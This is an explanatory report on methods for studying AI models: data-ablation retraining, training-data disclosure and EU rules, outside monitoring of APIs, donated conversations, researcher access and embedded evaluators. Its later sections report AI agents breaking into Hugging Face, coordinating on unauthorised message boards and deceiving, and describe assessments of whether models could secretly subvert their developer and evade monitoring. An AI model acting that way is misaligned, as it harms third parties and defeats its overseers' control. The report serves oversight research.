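To find out whether something in the training data causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to retrain the model on altered data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Pythia* (2023). They repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of some models' training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, and the retrained models showed less gender bias in the paper's tests. The same method could test whether skewed medical text makes a chatbot play down women's chest pain, at least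 in a small model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested whether a model would lack knowledge related to biological weapons if it had never read about the subject. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and filtered text on the subject out of some of the training sets. The filtered models lacked much of the knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as models protected by other methods could withstand.

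Training a model on data filtered to remove dangerous information gives much stronger evidence about where an ability comes from than asking a finished model any number of questions. It is more limited as evidence about products, because the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, and a chatbot's web search supplies information in this way.

### Do the findings apply to commercial models?

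Commercial language models learn from much of the same public web text as open models, by the same basic method, so there is reason to expect some findings from open models to carry over. The most obvious obstacle is the difference in size. *Pythia* reports that in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on some tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training text, but only after 65,000 steps, about 45 per cent of the way through training. The effect was largely absent from the smaller models. Other effects may appear only in models larger than the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights.

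Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so tests on a small open model probably underestimate how much a large commercial one could reproduce. It is harder to guess how findings about bias would change for a commercial model, because the Pythia models are base models and commercial developers add a lot of post-training. Developers also train on users' conversations and on text written by other models, and a researcher could not reconstruct either from the public web.

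Larger models with fully public training data would help, but the most capable downloadable models do not come with that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, measured by the length of the tasks they can do. It also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Some developers outside that sample have published their data, including a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. For now, researchers mostly have to choose between a model that resembles the leading products and one whose training text they can read.

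### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares how much companies publish about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

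The index has 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each answer separately, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and settled their differences by discussion. Companies could challenge the results before publication, and their challenges raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it puts into dealing with the index.

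The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made many of the others stricter. In 2025, companies averaged 15 per cent on the five questions about the training data's size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it from the description. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on these. The companies averaged 31 per cent on the 12 questions about where their data came from, but OpenAI answered only one of them adequately.

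The index's contamination criterion is whether a company measures and publishes the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. None of the 13 companies does so adequately, although 12 publish scores showing what their models can do. Knowing what a company trained its model to do would help researchers judge whether a new ability reflects generalisation. Seven companies list the abilities they targeted in post-training.

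IBM got every point for training data, including the one for third-party access. Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. That seems right, but disclosure is easier for some companies than for others. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. A company that has spent hundreds of millions on a training run has more to lose if a rival copies its recipe.

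### Reasons for withholding the data

Companies have a serious competitive reason to keep their training data secret, since choosing and cleaning it takes skill and greatly affects how well the model performs. But this does not justify withholding everything. If a company disclosed that 40 of a test's 100 questions were in its training data, competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model.

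Copyright claims give companies another reason to say little about their training data. A list of the books and websites used would help copyright owners sue, and Wan and colleagues cite the lawsuits as an incentive for secrecy. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The risk of being sued explains why a company would keep its data private, but it is a weak argument for letting it do so, because copyright owners need the same information to find out whether they have a claim.

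Privacy is the best argument against publishing the data in full. Text collected from the web includes names, addresses and medical histories, and some companies also train on conversations with their users. Filters miss some of this personal information, and it cannot be made private again once it is published.

None of these reasons prevents a company from letting outsiders inspect the data without releasing it. The company could keep the data on its own computers and let a vetted researcher submit searches, such as the text of 500 test questions, and take away only the counts. With the question-by-question results, the researcher could calculate the 70 per cent in the earlier example without removing any documents. Word-for-word searches would miss translations and paraphrases, so the researcher would also need to search by meaning. And someone would have to verify that the company had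 provided all of the data, which is harder than searching it.

In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers it provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the search results, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI replied that it had been making a change the newspaper had asked for, and that it did not believe any files were lost. Outsiders can evidently inspect training data, but if they work on the company's computers, they depend on the company to be careful as well as honest.

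### The European Union's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training data, including for models that they give away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum that the summary must contain. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

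The summary covers every stage of training. A company must name the large public datasets it used and describe what it collected from the web, when, and with which crawlers (programs that copy web pages). It must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it copied, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. It must say whether it trained on its users' data, which models on the market it used to generate training text, and how it respected copyright owners' objections and removed illegal content.

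The European Commission left much of what a researcher would need out of its template for disclosing training data, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies do not have to list individual works, give the proportions of different sources or report overlap with tests. For data licensed from copyright owners, they need only say that they have some and what type it is, such as text or images. They report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

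A summary of the training data could show that a model was trained on material from the website that hosts the SWE-bench projects, but not whether the training data included a particular problem or its solution. It could help a copyright owner or a researcher decide where to look next. It would not show why a chatbot treats men and women differently. The summary does not have to cover material that a system looks up while answering, unless the model is also trained on that material.

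Few companies complied quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. None came from the major developers, though several had released new models since the duty began. No company faced a fine at that point. California's own training-data transparency law took effect the same month, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

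Missing information about training data also affects the organisations that buy these models. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for choosing models for the German public sector, includes a check of each model's documentation against the EU's code of practice, which covers training data among other things. When the documentation is poor, a public office that has never seen the training data has to assess the risks in place of the company that has it.

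## Studying deployed systems from the outside

A researcher who cannot see a model's weights or training data can still question the deployed product repeatedly, collect conversations from people willing to share them, watch volunteers use it, or read reports of things that went wrong. None of this requires the developer's help, although the developer can make it difficult. The methods reveal different faults, and all of them work poorly for faults that are rare or that users don't notice.

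### Comparing versions of ChatGPT

In 2023 many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind it. One test asked whether a number was prime. In the study's first version, GPT-4 went from answering correctly nearly every time in March to 2.4 per cent of the time in June, as Gizmodo reported.

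But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "not prime". They judged both equally bad at the task. They also objected to the programming test, which failed any reply with extra text around the code and did not check whether the code was correct.

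Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers and more tasks, including counting the "happy" numbers in a range, which also takes several steps of simple arithmetic.

| Model and version | Primes, asked to reason step by step | Primes, asked for the answer only | Happy numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 84.0% | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.1% | 51.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 49.6% | 50.5% | 30.6% |
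| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 76.2% | 60.4% | 48.2% |

The 84 per cent score may not reflect real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the non-primes in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers non-prime and all the rest prime would score about 84 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut, which probably explains why the March model did so badly on their test.

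The June model did behave differently. Its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer reasoned step by step when asked to. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from a loss of ability, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without removing its capabilities. They add that this distinction is little help to someone whose software has stopped working.

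The comparison was possible only because OpenAI labelled the two versions and offered both at once. At the time, the company kept old versions for only a few months, and nobody outside it can repeat a test on a retired version. Chen and colleagues also tested the models through the API, with its default system prompt, so they could have missed faults in the ChatGPT app.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

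Finding unlabelled changes requires constant checking, which used to be expensive. One project, DailyBench, ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, brought the cost down to about 14 cents a year for hourly checks of one model at GPT-4.1's prices. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method compares averages over two periods:

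$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A large $S$ suggests that something has changed. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (a model as one particular provider serves it) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details, though one of those said that it made changes regularly. So nobody has confirmed these changes,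 and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities the method needs.

An overlapping team removed that last requirement. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which a model has two equally likely first words. A model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, $\tau$:

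$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If two tokens tie for the top score, each appears about half the time. If an update then raises one score by $\delta$, the odds in that token's favour become $e^{\delta/\tau}$ to 1, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a rise of 0.03 makes the odds about 20 to 1, and anyone who can read the replies can notice that the other token has almost disappeared.

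The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched an entry in a provider's public log, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model were going to an entirely different model. The method counted only changes with at least four stable days on either side, so it would miss a fault that lasted a weekend. The endpoints were also cheap on average, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models.

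Someone who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper version of an open-weight model can compare the provider's replies with those of a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this with queries that do not stand out, since a dishonest provider might otherwise recognise the test and answer it with the real model. The method doesn't work for Claude or ChatGPT, because outsiders have no genuine copy for comparison.

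Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed poor replies from Claude in August and early September of that year to infrastructure bugs. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, according to a team that monitored 53 endpoints. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problem. Regular outside checks might have revealed it sooner.

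In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three separate changes to the product each affected different users at different times, while the model's weights and the programming interface stayed the same. A researcher checking the interface every hour would probably have seen nothing wrong. The users were right that something had changed, but they only learned what it was from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

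### Donated and public conversations

People's conversations with a model show what they ask for in practice, which test questions cannot. The largest public collection, WildChat, comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to have their conversations published. It contains 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but nearly 95 per cent of those users had only one conversation, and users knew that others might read what they wrote.

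Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided both problems by asking 300 people for their full ChatGPT histories. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then share. Participants received $5 for their histories, which covered an average of 714 days. They had written most of the conversations before they heard of the study. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which a user followed at least one suggestion from the model rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent.

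The study required at least 100 conversations over 90 days, so that result excludes people who had only tried a chatbot a couple of times. All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the histories, and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors but prevents other researchers from checking how the team classified the conversations.

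*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations collected from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants did paid online piecework, and two-thirds were men. Probably few were office workers, which would lower the share of work conversations. The sample also leaves out people who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine.

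Volunteers may also differ from other users in the behaviour being studied. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked ChatGPT histories to records of paid research tasks. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated a history, and 425 of those returned for the follow-up. People who had used ChatGPT to cheat on such tasks had a good reason to drop out.

Even a large set of donated conversations is likely to miss rare failures. If something goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million, the chance that a set of 202,590 includes even one case is about 18 per cent.

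### User studies and incident databases

Watching people use a chatbot can reveal faults that test questions and conversation records don't make obvious. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would. When the models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the other group.

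A test of the models alone would have missed this. But the participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain may describe it differently or give up sooner. Experimenters also often have to build a substitute for the product. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) drew on a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers could control its instructions and memory, but it was not Replika or Character.AI, the companion products they also wanted to understand. For those they relied on 553 donated transcripts, of which only 145 were suitable.

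The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, read the reports on 150 incidents and sorted the incidents by type of system and kind of harm. Service robots, language and vision systems, and driverless cars were the most common types. The sample predates ChatGPT. The counts also cannot show which type was the most dangerous, because nobody knew how many people had used each system without trouble.

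People can report a harm only if they notice it. If a health chatbot tells a woman with chest pain to rest, she has no way of knowing that it would have sent a man with the same symptoms to hospital, so she has nothing to report and no journalist will write about it. Test questions that differ only in the patient's sex could reveal the difference. But if a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions over several months, a lawsuit or newspaper is more likely than a test to reveal it.

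### What companies learn from their own records

OpenAI can sample from all its users instead of the few who volunteer. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used more than a million ChatGPT conversations for a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. Software classified the messages, so no researcher had to read them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 per cent of the total to more than 70 per cent in about a year. OpenAI's 2026 report on India breaks down use there. Anthropic's Economic Index reports provide similar analysis for Claude, and the latest one that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite is from 2026.

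These reports include summary statistics, and OpenAI also published its categories and the instructions it gave the classifier. Outsiders can therefore check whether the classifier works, but because neither company released the conversations, they can't check whether the companies drew a fair sample or counted correctly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella add that OpenAI guessed users' gender from their names, whereas participants in their own study stated theirs.

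Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also ran OpenAI's classifier on their donated conversations. One of its categories, "expressing", covers messages in which people share feelings or chat without wanting information or a task done. OpenAI put this at about 11 per cent of messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that it had grown to roughly a fifth or more of conversations in all four countries. The countries may differ, or habits may have changed since OpenAI's sample. Part of the gap may also come from counting conversations instead of messages. Only OpenAI can rerun its analysis for those countries to find out.

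The reports also concentrate on what people use the products for. A company could use the same records to count how often its chatbot gave weaker advice to women with chest pain than to men, but it has little reason to publish the result. Anthropic's detailed explanation of its 2025 bugs, published after users had complained, is a partial exception. The company added that it did not usually share so much about its infrastructure. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes that passage with approval.

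### Suspended accounts, legal threats and cost

Testing a chatbot's safeguards means trying to make it break its rules, which is also what a malicious user does. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined how six developers treated researchers who do this. The study, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, combined interviews from March and April 2024 with a review of company policies. All six developers prohibited harmful content that safety researchers often try to produce. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found that four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney) had suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether it would reproduce protected images.

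Researchers also worried about being prosecuted or sued. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue over it. The Department of Justice has said it will not prosecute people for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how far it would protect someone who studies bias instead of security.

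Four of the six developers offered researchers cheaper access but chose who got it. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that companies could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed less of a threat to their business. When Anthropic donated credits to a US government programme for researchers, it excluded research on model safety. OpenAI gave the same programme $1.25 million in credits specifically for work on safety, testing and effects on society.

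OpenAI's more recent offer is much bigger and has a different purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* describes a programme that will give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of OpenAI's models by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000 in summer 2026. It is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to support outside science, 200 times the earlier credits. According to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists*, each participant gets roughly what a $200-a-month subscription provides, plus tools for subjects such as genetics and drug discovery.

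The programme gives scientists access to use a model, which is different from access to study it. A biologist can use it to design proteins without learning anything about how ChatGPT behaves. A computer scientist could use her free account to question the model, but she would have the same black-box access as any other subscriber, without the weights, other people's conversations or a list of recent changes. IBTimes UK cites unnamed analysts who call the programme a way to make scientists dependent on OpenAI. They may be right about the motive, but even an entirely generous offer could do little for research on ChatGPT itself.

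### Safe harbours and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts either, which could otherwise happen halfway through a study.

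Criminals could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. They also suggested that companies explain suspensions and review them properly. Companies had already made exceptions for a public hacking event in 2023, where Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through special interfaces that did not ban people for prohibited prompts, and participants worked on secured laptops. Such exceptions are easier to make at a supervised event than for thousands of researchers working from home.

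A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a centre to pass each report to every developer it might concern. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

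Companies have adopted parts of this. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had explicit legal safe harbours for security research, but Harrington and Vermeulen could not tell whether any of the six developers protected safety research. In 2025 both companies offered up to $25,000 for a single method that reliably defeated their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. They chose who could take part, and the offers did not cover other problems, such as sex bias. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A voluntary safe harbour helps researchers only if the company has adopted it, and it does not give them access to the company's records.

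### Opening up telemetry

Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to see telemetry directly, through a secure connection for high-risk uses of AI. Companies would supply records of events, traces of what the system did at each step, and a description of the model version involved. Researchers could then link a change in behaviour to a particular update, which would have helped with the Claude Code complaints. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

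The event records would use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Formally, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results $R$, the publishing method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise. If each person adds at most one to a count, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 means a typical error of about 10. An error of that size hardly matters if 12,000 women received poor advice about chest pain, but it could hide the problem completely if only 12 did.

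Adding noise protects counts much better than it protects conversations, and researchers often need to read the conversation to see what went wrong. Removing names is not enough because, as Karnam and colleagues acknowledge, a conversation can identify its author even without a profile attached. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this risk in donated histories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) looks at health information in particular. Those donors had agreed to take part, whereas most people in a company's telemetry would never have heard of the researcher reading it. Strauss and colleagues say companies could provide access with little effort because standard record formats already exist, but formats are the easiest part of the problem and leave these privacy risks unresolved.

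Companies also fear that the records would be used against them. This fear is reasonable, since in late 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times' copyright case. Strauss and colleagues propose a safe harbour modelled on banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions and cannot be sued for reporting them in good faith. The comparison is imperfect because the law forbids banks to reveal that they have made a report, whereas researchers need to publish. The protection would also have to cover only lawsuits over sharing the records, because shielding a company from lawsuits over the harm they reveal would leave injured users worse off.

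### What European law allows

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share some data with approved researchers who study serious risks to society, such as threats to public health. The detailed rules for requesting private data took effect in October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply through a national regulator.

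The right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Harrington and Vermeulen thought in 2024 that it could cover chatbots built into such services. By then two campaigning research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had asked Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot chatbot. It is less clear whether the right covers a chatbot with its own website and app. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but at the start of 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. Designating it as a search engine might also exclude conversations that involve no search, including many of those about chest pain. The GDPR offers researchers a more dependable route to these conversations, because each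 user can request her own history and decide whether to donate it.

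## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine unreleased models, training records and engineers' recollections, none of which a data request would produce. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators in. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated what they could see, ask and publish, so the value of the findings depends partly on those terms.

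### Access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a company can give an evaluator: use of the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators often get little of each. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments last more than 20 working days, long enough to design tests for a particular model, fix bugs in them and rerun them.

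Evaluators need to know which safeguards are switched on to interpret a test result. If a model gives no useful help with making a weapon, it may be incapable of helping, or a filter may have blocked the reply. An evaluator who can't tell which could pass a model that becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets around the filter.

Charnock and colleagues combine use of the model and information about it into three access levels.

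| Level | Use of the model | Information about it | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

They based the levels on existing research and discussions with experts, and claim only that AL3 "likely" allows the most accurate assessments. There is some reason to doubt even this, because in experiments with planted faults, tools that read a model's internals often added little. Real arrangements also don't always fit one level. The researchers who investigated OpenAI in July and August 2026 received more than a thousand records of one model's actions and reasoning, but could not query the model itself.

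The AEF-1 standard, which Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the evaluation's subject. Charnock and colleagues object that it does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Their own scheme does not cover who chooses the questions or who approves the results for publication, and evaluators and companies have argued a good deal about both.

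### Three arrangements in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate, and METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates models for safety risks. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions of the terms at length.

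| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from October | OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR | METR, Apollo (six people), Transluce, Goodfire |
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Materials | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Internal systems | Varies, but includes models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
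| Off limits | The main model involved, and direct access to data on OpenAI's systems | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything outside the agreed subject |
| Interviews | METR asked to speak to researchers, and spoke to nine | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and assessors can ask for others |
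| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None to METR | None to METR |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Anthropic has no veto and can require only narrow redactions | Apollo can publish, with redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, which it found with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated the attack. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a phase of the agents' joint project until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

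They also checked whether their evidence was complete by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, though most of the transcripts had small gaps.

Nobody could have read all of this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, or roughly 330 tokens, three people reading eight hours a day would cover

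$$3 \times 6 \times 8 \times 60 \times 330 \approx 2.9\ \text{million tokens},$$

which might be one transcript out of 1,300. So the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out passages for people to check. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data behind an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, as describing the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

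Using GPT-5.6 Sol in the investigation also created a conflict of interest of a sort, because about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had been running on it. The investigators found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it glossed over plainly deceptive behaviour. They did not catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. They also thought they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help, which is probably true.

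The investigators answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI in advance. Six closely resembled questions METR had suggested in a post the day before the agreement, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR's post had called two questions central to any such investigation: what motives drove the misbehaviour, and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but left out how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good the company's own investigation was.

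OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report therefore details what the agents did for about a week but is much less informative about why OpenAI had agents that would do this.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement is broader, because METR is there to assess the company's risks, incidents and practices in general. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch), Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

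Anthropic is building a system with three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can still require redactions, but evaluators can dispute them in public. Evaluators in the top tier have access like an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

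The accounts differ on what METR can see. Reuters reports that customer data, privileged material and model architecture are off limits. UA.News lists the same three as material Anthropic can remove from METR's publications, which suggests that METR might see some of it. The difference matters most for architecture, because a METR employee who knew how a model was built could consider that when judging its risks, even if the published report left it out.

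METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

Anthropic has a record of inviting a group that criticises it. In May, METR published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the section provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access.

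### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each of its assessors a different task. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
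- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce is reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Zvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

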